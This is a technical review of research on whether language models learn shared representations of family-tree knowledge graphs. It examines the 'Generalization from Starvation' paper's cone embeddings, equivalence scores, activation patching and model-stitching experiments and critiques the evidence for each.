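# Universal representations of knowledge graphs in language models: the "Generalization from Starvation" paper and its evidence

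## What the paper claims and how it compares representations

A knowledge graph is a set of entities with labelled relations between them, such as people linked by "mother of" and "descendant of". Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots, learn many such relations from text, and nobody chooses the form in which they store them. Inside the network, each person becomes a list of numbers, called a representation or an embedding, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Two networks with different sizes or random starting values could arrange the points for the same family very differently and still answer the same questions correctly. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, use the word universality for the claim that separately trained networks learn the same internal structures.

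In October 2024 three researchers at MIT reported hints of universality for knowledge graphs. Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024), in *Generalization from Starvation*, tell a single story that contains three claims:

1. Networks of very different sizes, in different settings, learn equivalent representations of the same graph. The settings are small multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, the simplest feed-forward networks) that train on nothing but the graph, language models that read an invented family tree in their prompt, and language models that learnt about a real family, such as the Kennedys, during training.
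2. One can join the early part of one network to the late part of another through a small trained map, and the hybrid still works. This is model stitching.
3. Scarcity causes the convergence. A network that lacks the capacity to memorize everything, or whose tasks compete for that capacity, has to find general representations, and general representations tend to be the same ones. The authors call this "intelligence from starvation".

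Any of these claims could be true without the others. Networks might converge for reasons unrelated to scarcity. When Baek and colleagues stitched whole language models together, they trained and tested the connection between them on ordinary text rather than knowledge graphs, so a working hybrid is at best indirect evidence about how models represent family trees. The "starvation" in the title refers to a shortage of network capacity, meaning trainable weights, not of data. According to Baek and colleagues, data is so plentiful that a language model can never memorize all of it.

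### The change of title and abstract

The first version appeared on 10 October 2024. The authors later revised the paper and renamed it *Investigating Representation Universality: Case Study on Genealogical Representations*. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS lists it under that name for 2025 but gives no track, so it is unclear whether the paper went through review for the main conference or for a workshop, where the bar is usually lower.

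The authors changed the abstract's claims as well as the title. In the 2024 abstract, they reported equivalent representations in models with 10² to 10⁹ parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), wrote that these representations "optimize generalization to unseen examples", and offered starvation as the reason. None of this is in the revised abstract, where they ask whether LLMs use universal geometric structures for graph-like knowledge and present two lines of evidence that "might support" the idea. The first is a causal test in which they trained a probe to find a tree-like pattern in the internal activity of language models, then swapped parts of that activity to see whether the answers about ancestry changed. They repeated this on five models. The second is the stitching of language models with between 410 million and 8 billion parameters, which they now score by how much worse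 the hybrid predicts the next word than the original models do.

The first abstract ended with a cause, while the second ends with a real difficulty: "the lack of ground truth representations of graphs" makes it hard to study how LLMs represent them. A good representation of a ranking is easy to write down, as points on a line in the right order. But nobody has a correct representation of a family with uncles and in-laws to compare with the model's, and in the 2024 version Baek and colleagues had already conceded that they did not understand how networks process a relation like brother-in-law. Researchers are therefore left comparing models with each other or with toy networks, and their conclusions depend heavily on what they count as "the same".

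### Embeddings, decoders and equivalence

The formal set-up has *n* entities and *m* relations. Each relation takes an ordered pair of entities and gives 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not. In link prediction, a network trains on a random portion of the pairs, then estimates the probability that each relation holds for the remaining pairs.

Baek and colleagues divide the network that does this into two parts. The embedding assigns every entity a point in a *d*-dimensional space. The decoder takes two of these points and outputs *m* probabilities, one for each relation. Many popular methods for knowledge graphs also give each relation a vector and combine the vectors by a formula the designer fixes in advance. The MIT group instead let the decoder learn its own rule for every relation, reasoning that networks "in the wild" have this freedom too. They therefore study the *n* entity points together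 with the rules the decoder learns.

Some rules are better than others because relations have logical properties. For example, "belongs to the same family as" is symmetric and transitive. If it holds from person 1 to person 2 and from 2 to 3, it must also hold from 2 to 1, 3 to 2, 1 to 3 and 3 to 1, so two observed facts imply four more. Properties can also link different relations. A parent's parent is a grandparent, for instance, which the authors call meta-transitivity. They define an embedding and its decoder as optimal if together they guarantee all such properties.

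The paper's worked example is the relation "greater than". Each number has its own position on a line, and the decoder outputs 1 whenever the first point lies to the right of the second. This guarantees transitivity, because a point to the right of *b* is also to the right of everything to the left of *b*. If the embedding instead scatters the numbers at random and the decoder memorizes a yes or no for each training pair, the decoder can be perfect on those pairs but is useless on any others. For "descendant of", the counterpart of the ordered line is the cone embedding, in which every descendant lies inside a fixed cone that starts at its ancestor.

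Read literally, the definition of optimality includes a decoder that outputs "no" for every pair. Such a decoder never violates transitivity, because it never outputs "yes" for the two facts from which a third would follow. Optimality is therefore meaningful only for a network that also fits its training data.

For a given embedding and decoder, the reversible transformations of the points that leave every decoder output unchanged form a symmetry group. Two representations are equivalent if one of these transformations turns the first into the second. For "greater than", the decoder's output depends only on the order of the points, so any transformation that preserves the order qualifies. The sets {−3.14, 1.41, 3.14} and {1, 2, 3} are therefore equivalent, even though the gaps between neighbouring points are 4.55 and 1.73 in the first set and both 1 in the second.

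### Two ways to score similarity

With a relation this simple one can work out the symmetry group on paper. With a language model one cannot, so Baek and colleagues turn equivalence into a measurement. They take the points from model A, fit a map that carries them into the space of model B, and feed the result to B's decoder. The accuracy that B's decoder reaches is the equivalence score, or AAT-ES. The letters AAT stand for "almost affine transformation", the kind of map they allow:

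f(E) = b + Σₖ cₖEₖ + ε Σₖₗ dₖₗEₖEₗ

Here E is a point with coordinates E₁, E₂ and so on, and training sets the coefficients b, c and d. The first two terms form an affine map, which can shift, rotate, stretch and shear the cloud of points but cannot bend it. The last term, with ε much smaller than 1, allows a slight bend to absorb what the authors regard as superfluous nonlinearities from training. When they join two language models, they set ε to zero.

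Some map of this sort is necessary. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two transformers (the architecture behind LLMs) with the same design, trained on the same tasks from different random starting points. They computed the same function, but their internal coordinates differed by a rotation that the author could not distinguish statistically from a random one, so comparing them number by number would have shown nothing in common.

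But fitting a map also makes high scores easier to get. An affine map from *d* dimensions can send any *d* + 1 points in general position to any chosen targets, so with few entities and many dimensions, even a meaningless embedding could score high. When Baek and colleagues compare language models with small networks, they first compress the language model's representations to ten dimensions, and they compare the scores with those of random embeddings. The margin over random is much more informative there than the score itself. A low score does not rule out equivalence, because the definition allows any invertible map that preserves the outputs, however nonlinear, while the score is based only on nearly affine maps.

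The usual alternative is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which needs no decoder or training. Both models get the same inputs, and a table for each model records how similar its representations of each pair of inputs are. CKA measures how well the two tables agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rotating all of a model's points together doesn't change its table, so CKA avoids the rotation problem without a fitted map.

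Baek and colleagues prefer their own score because CKA doesn't account for how a representation is used. Many arrangements can work equally well with one decoder and still differ in which points are close together. For example, the sets {1, 2, 10} and {1, 9, 10} have the same order, so the greater-than decoder gives identical outputs on both, which makes them equivalent by definition. But the middle point is close to the lowest in the first set and close to the highest in the second, so the basic linear form of CKA gives the pair only about 0.44.

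Baek and colleagues mistakenly describe CKA as a nearest-neighbour metric. It uses the whole table of similarities, and Yao and Feucht (2024) list it separately from the nearest-neighbour measures in *Universality*, an online notebook on the subject. The objection to CKA still holds despite this mistake, but the paper uses CKA to compare how different language models represent a family tree, perhaps because an LLM has no separate decoder for ancestry that could be extracted and reused. Those comparisons therefore have the weakness that Baek and colleagues identify.

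### What universality means, and what it would be good for

The idea goes back to 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues, who were studying image-recognition networks, speculated that analogous features and circuits form in different networks. A feature is something a network has learned to detect, such as a curve, and a circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out a computation.

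Researchers have since looked for the same thing in language models, mostly with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), auxiliary networks that break a model's activity into many separate features. Their findings suggest a partial overlap. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models* (2024) cites findings that features for the months of the year lie in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3 8B, which come from different developers, but that a notable percentage of features appear in one autoencoder and not in another. In *Semantic Convergence* (2025), Son, Rathore and colleagues compared the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma-2 and found the most overlap in the middle layers.

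Networks with similar representations do not necessarily behave similarly, either. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde et al. (2025) studied networks that resist deliberately misleading inputs. These networks had very similar representations in some settings, though not consistently across datasets, and their predictions did not converge as robustness increased. Klabunde et al. therefore call the universality "partial".

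The most ambitious version comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they train with different objectives and on different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's ideal reality, of which people see only the shadows. The paper's main new evidence is that as vision models and language models grow, they measure the distance between items in increasingly similar ways. According to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, a team at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, has since revisited the hypothesis and found that the width and depth of the networks bias the similarity scores. After correcting for this bias, the team still found agreement, but only about which items are close neighbours.

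The family-tree paper and this hypothesis use different criteria for convergence, so the paper's claim is not a special case of the hypothesis. As Yao and Feucht point out, Huh and colleagues claim that the similarities between items converge, which is the kind of convergence CKA measures. Baek and colleagues claim that representations converge up to differences that leave a decoder's answers unchanged. The sets {1, 2, 10} and {1, 9, 10} would agree by Baek and colleagues' criterion but match fairly poorly by Huh and colleagues' criterion. The proposed causes also differ. Huh and colleagues expect bigger models to converge more, while the starvation hypothesis attributes the pressure to converge to a shortage of capacity.

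If some strong form of universality held, interpretability would take much less work, because shared representations would let results from a small network carry over to a large one. At present, a researcher who has analyzed one model can't be sure that any of the findings apply to the next. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, says in its summary of *Investigating Representation Universality* that correcting factual errors, removing biases and spotting deceptive outputs could become less specific to each model. Baek and colleagues had much the same uses in mind in the 2024 version, along with removing dangerous knowledge, such as how to design a bioweapon.

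How much of this would follow depends on the kind of sameness. If two models agree only up to a fitted map, a tool built for one of them needs that map before it works on the other. This is easy to miss, as the LessWrong experiment with the two identically designed transformers shows. By a common measure, about 98% of the features that autoencoders found in one network had a match in the other. But the author reports that applying one network's autoencoder directly to the other's activity revealed a "catastrophic encoder failure" that this measure had not detected.

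## Family trees in small networks and in language models

The first evidence comes from small networks whose embeddings can be plotted in two dimensions. Baek and colleagues trained MLPs on the family trees of the American Kennedys, the Indian Nehru-Gandhis and the European Rothschilds. The networks learned each person's position along with the decoder's weights. For each family, the researchers trained 200 networks from different random initial values for 3,000 steps each on the relation "descendant of". They repeated this with a set of 18 relations, from "father" to "sister-in-law". They then examined people's positions in the networks that reached 100% accuracy on their training pairs.

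### Why a cone works

In the networks that learned "descendant of", the points often formed a cone embedding. On a flat drawing the cone is a wedge, with the same shape and direction for everyone. Baek and colleagues wrote down a reference decoder for the tidiest case, in which the edges of the wedge are horizontal and vertical:

p(i, j) = σ(xᵢ − xⱼ) · σ(yᵢ − yⱼ)

Here p is the probability that person j descends from person i, and x and y are their coordinates. The sigmoid σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. Training sets only its steepness. The product is close to 1 only when j is clearly both to the left of i and below it.

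This rule guarantees transitivity. If j descends from i and k descends from j, then j is to the left of and below i, and k is to the left of and below j, so k also lies in i's wedge. The same is true of any convex cone, whatever its tilt, width or number of dimensions, because two steps within the cone's directions add up to a step that is also within them. Transitivity also holds with the sigmoid's soft edges. Each factor is below 1, so the product can exceed 0.5 only if both factors do, and a further step left and down raises them both.

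For a true tree, in which everyone has one listed parent, a suitable arrangement always exists in two dimensions. Take a root A with children B and C, where B has children D and E, and C has one child, F. Walk through the tree twice, always visiting a parent before the children and finishing one branch before starting the next. Going left first gives the order A, B, D, E, C, F, and going right first gives A, C, F, B, E, D. Each person's places in the two walks, with minus signs, become the coordinates:

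| Person | Left-first place | Right-first place | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | (−1, −1) |
| B | 2 | 4 | (−2, −4) |
| C | 5 | 2 | (−5, −2) |
| D | 3 | 6 | (−3, −6) |
| E | 4 | 5 | (−4, −5) |
| F | 6 | 3 | (−6, −3) |

One person descends from another exactly when both of their coordinates are smaller than the other person's. D's coordinates are both smaller than B's, so D descends from B. F has a smaller first coordinate than B but a larger second one, so F doesn't. This method works for every tree because both walks reach ancestors before their descendants, while the two walks reach people on separate branches in opposite orders.

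The cone rule can represent any tree, but only some genealogies that list both parents. Suppose one person has a child with each of three partners, and none of these four adults descends from another. No adult may then lie both to the left of and below another, so the four must form a staircase from upper left to lower right. A child who is to the left of and below two of them is also to the left of and below anyone between them on the staircase. Each child's parents must therefore be neighbours on it, and since nobody has more than two neighbours, the third partner's child has no correct position.

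*Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings*, by Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann, had already built cones into embeddings of "is a" hierarchies. It used hyperbolic space because distances there grow exponentially, as does the number of branches in a hierarchy. The MIT networks learned cones in ordinary flat space, without anyone imposing the rule. Cones therefore look like a natural solution, at least for a network with only two dimensions.

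### How often the cone appears

Baek and colleagues write in their main text that networks with different random starts "converge" to cone embeddings, and the appendix gives the counts. For every successful "descendant of" network, they fitted an almost affine map from its points to the reference decoder and checked whether that decoder reached at least 99% accuracy. The percentages below are of the successful networks.

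| Family | "Descendant of": perfect training accuracy, of 200 | Of these, at least 99% with the reference decoder | 18 relations: perfect training accuracy, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | 123 | 57 (46%) | 52 |
| Nehru-Gandhi | 199 | 171 (86%) | 194 |
| Rothschild | 190 | 124 (65%) | 85 |

Passing the test is good evidence of a cone because a quadratic map from a plane to a plane has only 12 free coefficients, enough to place about six people at arbitrary points but not everyone in a large family tree. The 99% threshold is also suitably strict, since most pairs of relatives are not ancestor and descendant. In the six-person tree above, the relation holds for only 8 of the 30 ordered pairs, so a decoder that always outputs "no" is correct 73% of the time. In a balanced binary tree of 15 people, it is correct 84% of the time.

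The counts suggest that the cone is a common solution rather than a universal one. More than half of the successful Kennedy networks failed the test, as did 160 of 512 across the three families. Some of the failures may be cones too bent for an almost affine map to straighten, or errors in the fitting. Others may be networks that memorized their training pairs. Baek and colleagues selected networks by training accuracy, and the appendix doesn't break down the results by accuracy on unseen pairs. If most of the failures were memorizers, the cone could still be close to universal among networks that generalize, but the table can't establish this.

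A network can reach perfect training accuracy on this kind of task and still generalize poorly. Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on two family trees in 1986, and a modern reproduction by the GitHub project cybertronai used 96 facts for training and held back 4. Six of ten random seeds reached 100% training accuracy, but the ten runs averaged only 1.9 correct out of the 4 held-back facts. One of the better networks identified Gina's grandmother as her mother.

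The later version of the paper, *Investigating Representation Universality*, returns to a toy problem. According to IAIFI's summary, the researchers trained small networks on a 15-node tree and found cones across nine random seeds and two tree shapes, one balanced and one irregular. The limit of two dimensions, according to the summary, forced the network into a compact arrangement. The summary doesn't include the number of networks that failed, so the nine cones can't replace the less favorable counts from 200 starts.

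Baek and colleagues had no reference decoder for the 18 relations, so they fed each network's embeddings into the other networks' decoders. They describe the resulting equivalence scores as often "strikingly high". Plots of the embeddings showed that most networks had developed one axis for generation and another for gender. The embeddings also reflected sibling order and which people were couples.

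The labels explain part of this agreement. "Father" and "mother" differ only in gender, and "son" and "grandfather" differ in generation, so a network needs something like these features to answer without memorizing. It is therefore unsurprising that two networks both encode gender. The high equivalence scores are better evidence because they depend on whether another network's decoder can use the arrangement, but they don't show how networks handle the harder relations. Language models also did badly on relations such as "uncle" and "brother-in-law" when they had to answer without step-by-step reasoning.

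### Finding the Kennedys inside a language model

A language model has no separate list of points for the Kennedys, so the researchers had to choose which of its internal vectors to study. They told each model to recall the family's tree, then asked whether one person was a given relation of another. They recorded the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to, at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the first person's name. These models process text from left to right, so the model hasn't yet reached the relation or the second name. The vector can contain what the model associates with the first person, but not the answer to the question.

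In another set-up, the prompt described an invented family, with one sentence for each parent and child. The model could therefore answer only from the prompt. The invented tree had the same shape as the Kennedy tree but different names.

The authors compared language models using CKA, which measures how similar their representations are but not how the models use them. Different models' representations of the Kennedys were most alike in the early to middle layers, and more alike between models of similar size than between models of different sizes. One third of the way through the layers, most of Meta's Llama models had similar representations. Each model's own layers mostly split into two blocks of layers with similar representations. The authors interpret the earlier block as forming concepts and the later one as preparing the next word.

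These patterns only weakly support a claim of universality. If models agree mainly with others of their own size or from their own developer, shared training methods could account for much of the agreement. Names could also contribute, since every model was trained on the same ones. The Kennedys share a surname and reuse first names, so two models could both represent the Josephs as similar to each other without sharing a representation of who was whose father. Keeping the names in the invented family but shuffling who is related to whom could help show whether the agreement comes from names or from family relations.

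### Llama against random numbers

Baek and colleagues then compared a language model with the small networks. They first pruned the Kennedy tree to the people whose relationships the model could identify reliably. Starting from the root and moving outward generation by generation, they asked the model yes-or-no questions about how each new person was related to everyone already included. They added the person if the model correctly answered every question whose answer was "yes" and more than 80% of all the questions. A model that always answers "no" fails the first condition, and one that always answers "yes" will usually fail the second.

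"Generalization from Starvation" next reduced the vectors from Llama-3.1-70B to their first ten principal components, the ten directions in which the vectors vary most. A fitted map converted these ten numbers into a point in the plane of a small network, whose decoder then answered the ancestry questions. Llama's representations scored higher than random embeddings, both for the Kennedys, recalled from training, and for the family given in the prompt. The paper shows this in histograms but does not give a number for the size of the gap.

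The map has 132 coefficients, with 1 constant, 10 linear and 55 quadratic ones for each of the two output coordinates. That is enough to send up to 66 points in general position to any targets, and a family pruned to the relatives whom a model can place reliably is unlikely to be larger than that. The small factor ε limits the quadratic terms, but the constant and linear terms alone are enough to do this for 11 people.

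*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) raises the same concern about flexible probes in general. The usual remedy is to fit the map on some of the people and score it on the rest, but Baek and colleagues do not report such a split.

Random embeddings had the same map available and did worse, so Llama's vectors must have contained something useful, but it could be much less than a family tree. "Generalization from Starvation" reports that gender was often the top principal component and that the following ones carried some information about generation. A model can infer gender from a first name, and it can often guess a famous person's generation from when they lived. Even crude information about generation can give high accuracy on this task. In the six-person tree, a decoder that answers "yes" only when the supposed ancestor is the root gets 27 of 30 pairs right. In the balanced tree of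 15, it gets 190 of 210, or 90%, although it treats everyone below the root as childless.

A better baseline would give the same model the same names in a family with different relationships. If the resulting vectors fitted the original tree just as well, the score would not depend on ancestry. Comparing with random embeddings can't rule this out, and the test covered only one language model, so it is weak evidence that networks across seven orders of magnitude in size share a representation.

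### Testing whether the model uses the cone

High scores of this kind would not show that a language model uses the structure when it answers, so the causal test in the later version matters. The cone probe in *Investigating Representation Universality* isolates a "tree-like" subspace of the residual stream, which is a smaller set of directions within the full space. The probe was meant to find directions in which descendants lie inside their ancestors' cones.

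The researchers then used activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another. According to IAIFI's summary, they copied activity from a different family tree, and the models' answers "changed accordingly". Neither the abstract nor the summary gives the probe's accuracy or the share of answers that changed for any of the five models, so the size of the effect is unclear.

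The intervention improves on the histograms, because a map can fit a few points well without affecting any of the model's answers. The prompts are also easier to control than the model's knowledge of the Kennedys, since researchers can invent as many family trees as they like, train the probe on some and test it on others.

However, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2024) showed that patching a subspace can produce a convincing but false result. Suppose a model's activity has two directions. The first tracks some fact, with a value of −1 or 1, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second affects the output but is normally 0. An ordinary pair of inputs then gives the points (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Patching along the diagonal between the two directions copies the second point's diagonal component into the first, which gives (0, 1). This switches on the second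 direction, so the output changes to match the fact, even though the model never used either direction to process it.

Makelov et al. also describe a case where subspace patching succeeded, in a sentence-completion task where earlier researchers had worked out by hand where the relevant information was. They argue that patching is less prone to the illusion in the residual stream than inside a transformer's MLP layers. The cone probe operates in the residual stream, which counts in favour of the family-tree result. But that result has no known correct answer to check the subspace against, and the revised abstract ends on this difficulty.

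A patch that combines one family's tree-like component with the rest of another family's activity could also create a vector that the model never produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows how such "divergent" representations can activate hidden pathways and make a wrong hypothesis look right.

Removing the subspace is a further check on whether the model uses it, because removing one that the model ignores should not change its predictions. In a similar task, a model reads words generated by a random walk on a graph and has to predict a valid neighbour. jackransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the subspace that reflected the graph, and the probability that the model gave to valid neighbours fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Removing a random subspace left it at 89.7%. The model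 evidently used the subspace but still predicted fairly well without it.

One possible reason is that the same information exists elsewhere in the vector. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) notes that a single low-dimensional probe may not capture all the information about which nodes are connected. The same could be true of ancestry. A cone probe can detect only cones, so even if patching succeeded in all five models, each could also store the family in some other form, and that form could differ between models.

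## Joining two language models with a linear layer

The cone probe examines one language model at a time, so Baek and colleagues used model stitching to compare models directly. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method for image-recognition networks in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a general test of whether networks learn the same things. They described two extremes. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every network develops internal representations that are incompatible with those of all others. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, all successful networks have similar internal representations, so the early layers of one should work in another.

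### How to build a hybrid

A language model first turns each token into a vector (the embedding step, E), then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and finally converts them into probabilities for the next token (the unembedding step, U). Suppose model A has layers H₀, H₁ and so on, and model B has *m* layers, K₀ to Kₘ₋₁. The hybrid keeps the first *k* layers of A and the last *l* layers of B:

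B∘A = U_B · Kₘ₋₁ ··· Kₘ₋ₗ · S · Hₖ₋₁ ··· H₀ · E_A

The text enters on the right and the prediction comes out on the left. S is the stitching layer, a matrix that converts each of A's vectors into a vector of the width that B expects. Both models stay frozen, and training adjusts only S, to minimize the usual loss for next-token prediction:

L(S) = −Σᵢ log P(vᵢ | v₀ … vᵢ₋₁; S)

Here the v's are the tokens of the text. The loss is high when the hybrid gives a low probability to the token that comes next.

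The same matrix S acts on every position separately, so only the layers of A and B can combine information from different words. S is large, with about 16.8 million weights, because Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both use vectors of 4,096 numbers. Overfitting is still less of a worry than with the family trees, because text is plentiful and the researchers tested the hybrids on text outside the training set.

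Models from different developers usually divide text into different tokens. When they do, A reads the text in its own tokens, and the correct prediction at each position is the first token that B's tokenizer would produce from the remaining text. For example, if A splits "grandmother" into "grand" and "mother", after "grand" the hybrid has to predict the first token B's tokenizer would produce from "mother" and the words after it. B may normally treat "grandmother" as one token, so its back half has to work with token boundaries that were rare in its training.

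### What the hybrids could do

Baek and colleagues used eight publicly available models: OPT with 1.3, 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters; Pythia with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion; Mistral-7B-Instruct; and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They joined models of different sizes within a family and models from different families. The training text came from a version of the Pile, a large mixed collection of documents, that excludes copyrighted material. They cut each sample off at 2,048 tokens and measured the loss on 2,000 random test samples.

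Hybrids worked at a range of joining points and wrote fluent sentences, though their loss was somewhat higher than that of the original models. One hybrid, which switched from Pythia-410M to Pythia-1.4B a fifth of the way through, described functional magnetic resonance imaging as a technique that uses magnetic fields "to generate images of the heart". This is almost right, but the method is known for imaging the brain. One can't tell whether the join caused the error without seeing the original models' answers.

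The 2024 paper shows the losses only in graphs, and the abstract of *Investigating Representation Universality* gives no figures for its relative measure. As an illustration, if the loss rose from 2.0 to 2.2, a 10% degradation, the geometric mean probability of the correct token would fall from 13.5% to 11.1%.

The graphs compare each hybrid's loss with the average loss of its two parent models. When one parent is much better than the other, a hybrid can come close to this average and still be clearly worse than the better parent. Bansal and colleagues instead subtract the loss of the model that supplies the back half, which directly measures how much replacing that model's early layers increases the loss.

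The results depended heavily on which layers were joined. The embedding layer was extremely hard to connect to any other part of a model. Middle layers connected reasonably well, and results became worse when the second model took over at a later layer. Baek and colleagues infer that language models of different sizes and designs may go through similar stages, in which they turn tokens into concepts in the early layers, process those concepts in the middle layers and mainly predict the next token near the end.

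Missing layers could be a simpler explanation for part of this pattern. In one set of experiments, the researchers fixed the cut in the first model at one-sixth or one-half of its depth and varied the point where the second model took over. If the first model stops halfway and the second starts at 90% of its depth, the hybrid has only about 60% of the usual number of layers. It would probably predict worse even if the two models represented everything identically, because it skips much of the computation. Joining a model to itself with the same cuts would show how much of the increase in loss comes from the missing layers. Joins at equal relative depth avoid this problem, so the hybrids with only slightly higher losses are the better evidence for shared stages.

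### What a working hybrid does and doesn't establish

Few tokens in the Pile depend on who is descended from whom, so a hybrid could lose everything the original models had learned about the Kennedys with hardly any effect on its average loss. The paper's family-tree questions would have been a more relevant test of how the hybrids handle knowledge graphs.

The experiments also can't show that a shortage of capacity makes models compatible, because they used existing models that differ in more than size. To test the starvation hypothesis by stitching, one would have to train models that differ only in capacity and compare how well they stitch.

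It is also difficult to infer a shared representation from a successful join. Baek and colleagues successfully fed the output of layers 0–15 of Pythia-410M into layers 2–23 of Pythia-1.4B. Both models have 24 layers, so the join connects a point two-thirds of the way through the small model to a point near the start of the large one. The hybrid has 38 layers and repeats much of the processing. If a successful join meant that the two layers represent the same thing, the small model's vectors after 16 layers would have to match the large model's vectors after only two.

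The researchers' explanation is that the middle layers still carry some information about individual tokens, and that the stitching layer can "reset" the representation to this earlier state. This is plausible, since each transformer layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it. But if so, the stitching layer can discard the concepts the first model has formed, and the second model can then form its own. A join that does this isn't an equivalence by the paper's definition, which requires an invertible transformation.

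*Model Stitching*, a 2022 paper by Hernandez and colleagues, found the same thing in small image-recognition networks. Late layers of one network could feed into much earlier layers of another with high accuracy. The researchers hypothesized that the stitching layer was producing vectors that differed from those the second network expected but happened to give similar results.

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) replaced the front of an image network with random noise. For each class they picked a random vector, scattered points around it and trained a stitching layer to connect these clusters to a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The hybrid's accuracy was below 5% at the first two joining points, 96.6% at the third and 100% at the last three, compared with 76.1% for the original network on real photographs.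 They also joined the front of a network trained only on patches of colour to the back of one trained on grey handwritten digits. With each colour standing for a digit, this hybrid reached 100%.

Noise works here because each cluster already corresponds to a label, so the stitching layer only has to map it to a region that the second network labels correctly. When Smith and colleagues spread the clusters out until they overlapped, accuracy fell. This explanation is less applicable to language models because the next token depends on the preceding words, which the front model must either process or preserve for the back model. A language hybrid that performs well is therefore evidence that the front model's vectors contain the information needed for prediction in a form that a linear map can convert, but it doesn't establish that the two models use the same features to represent that information.

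Baek and colleagues trained the linear layer on the final task, which makes the test even more lenient. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) argue in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* that training on the final task can be too forgiving, while forcing the stitched vectors to match the second network's own vectors can be too strict, because it penalizes differences that the later layers ignore. Balogh and Jelasity examine the same choice in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*.

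As a remedy, Athanasiadis and colleagues create images that look like noise but have almost the same representations in the front network as real photographs. They train the stitching layer on these images and test the hybrid on real photographs. If the second network responds to the artificial images quite differently than to the photographs, the hybrid's outputs no longer match that network's well. Ordinary image networks and those that resist misleading inputs were less similar by this test than earlier stitching had suggested.

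The stitching layer might do the learning itself, so Bansal and colleagues kept it simple and checked it by joining the front of an untrained network to the back of a trained one. The combined network performed poorly, especially when they joined the two at later layers. By contrast, joining trained image networks that differed only in their random starting values raised the error by at most about 3 percentage points. Stitching also ignores irrelevant differences. For example, appending 1,000 random numbers to every vector lowers the CKA score, but a stitching layer can drop them.

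Some pairs of networks do not stitch well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that, among language models that performed equally well on the ordinary test, stitching could distinguish those that generalized to a new kind of test from those that did not. When Smith and colleagues joined a network trained on artificially restyled photographs to an ordinary ImageNet network, the best accuracy was 49%, compared with 76% for the ordinary network alone.

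Baek and colleagues' failures with the embedding layer also show that a linear map can't make up for all the missing processing. But they report no join with an untrained model, and their only baseline is the loss of the original models. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) recommends stitching from a randomly initialized network to measure unwanted learning by the linear map. This control would be especially useful for joins into early layers, since even an untrained transformer carries token information forward in its residual stream.

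### Similar geometry

Later studies compare models without relying on a hybrid's overall loss. Their results look contradictory unless one distinguishes between whether the points are arranged similarly, whether a probe made for one model works on another, and whether the models use the information in the same way.

Conclusions about how similarly models arrange points depend on the baseline. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. Trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, while untrained models with random weights scored 0.864, so by this measure training made the models less alike. The researchers attribute much of the apparent convergence to shared architecture.

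Some of the high scores may instead come from the measure, because ordinary CKA is high even for noise when there are few inputs and the vectors are long. Two sets of independent random vectors with 2,000 coordinates each would score about 0.71 on 800 inputs and 0.91 on 200. But Usama and Chang also measured how often models agree on which inputs are close neighbours, and the untrained models again scored higher than the trained ones, 0.592 against 0.435. Either way, the CKA scores for the Kennedy family are hard to interpret without the scores of untrained models, which Baek and colleagues do not report.

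Correcting the bias considerably lowers the scores between model families. *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, whose author was four weeks into interpretability research, used 10,000 texts and a version of CKA that leaves out each input's similarity to itself. The Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters averaged 0.605 across pairs of layers, while four pairs of models from different families averaged between 0.05 and 0.11. These scores were still higher than in any of 500 random shufflings of the inputs, so the similarity was real but small.

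Models may even share a little of their coordinate system. *Features of SAEs are universal* found the rotation between two networks indistinguishable from a random one. But *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compared the axes of Pythia-160M with those of other models and found an average alignment of 0.27, against 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is tiny but appeared in all 12 pairs.

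### Probes and features that transfer

A fitted map can let tools built for one model work on another, at least within a family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes affine maps between models of different sizes in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families. The researchers trained two maps together, one in each direction, and penalized them for changing a vector that was mapped to the other model and back. This prevents a map from discarding most of what the first model has computed, as the join between the Pythias might have done. The maps mostly preserved next-token predictions. They could also transfer sparse autoencoder features, probes and steering vectors (vectors added to a model's activity to change its behaviour). The paper calls this weak universality.

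Across families the results are much poorer. In *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, the author fitted linear maps on general text and used them to transfer probes for simple yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%:

| Measure | Llama-3.2 1B and 3B | Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Average corrected CKA | 0.605 | 0.112 |
| Is the text about sport? | 97% | 71% |
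| Is the text toxic? | 74% | 64% |

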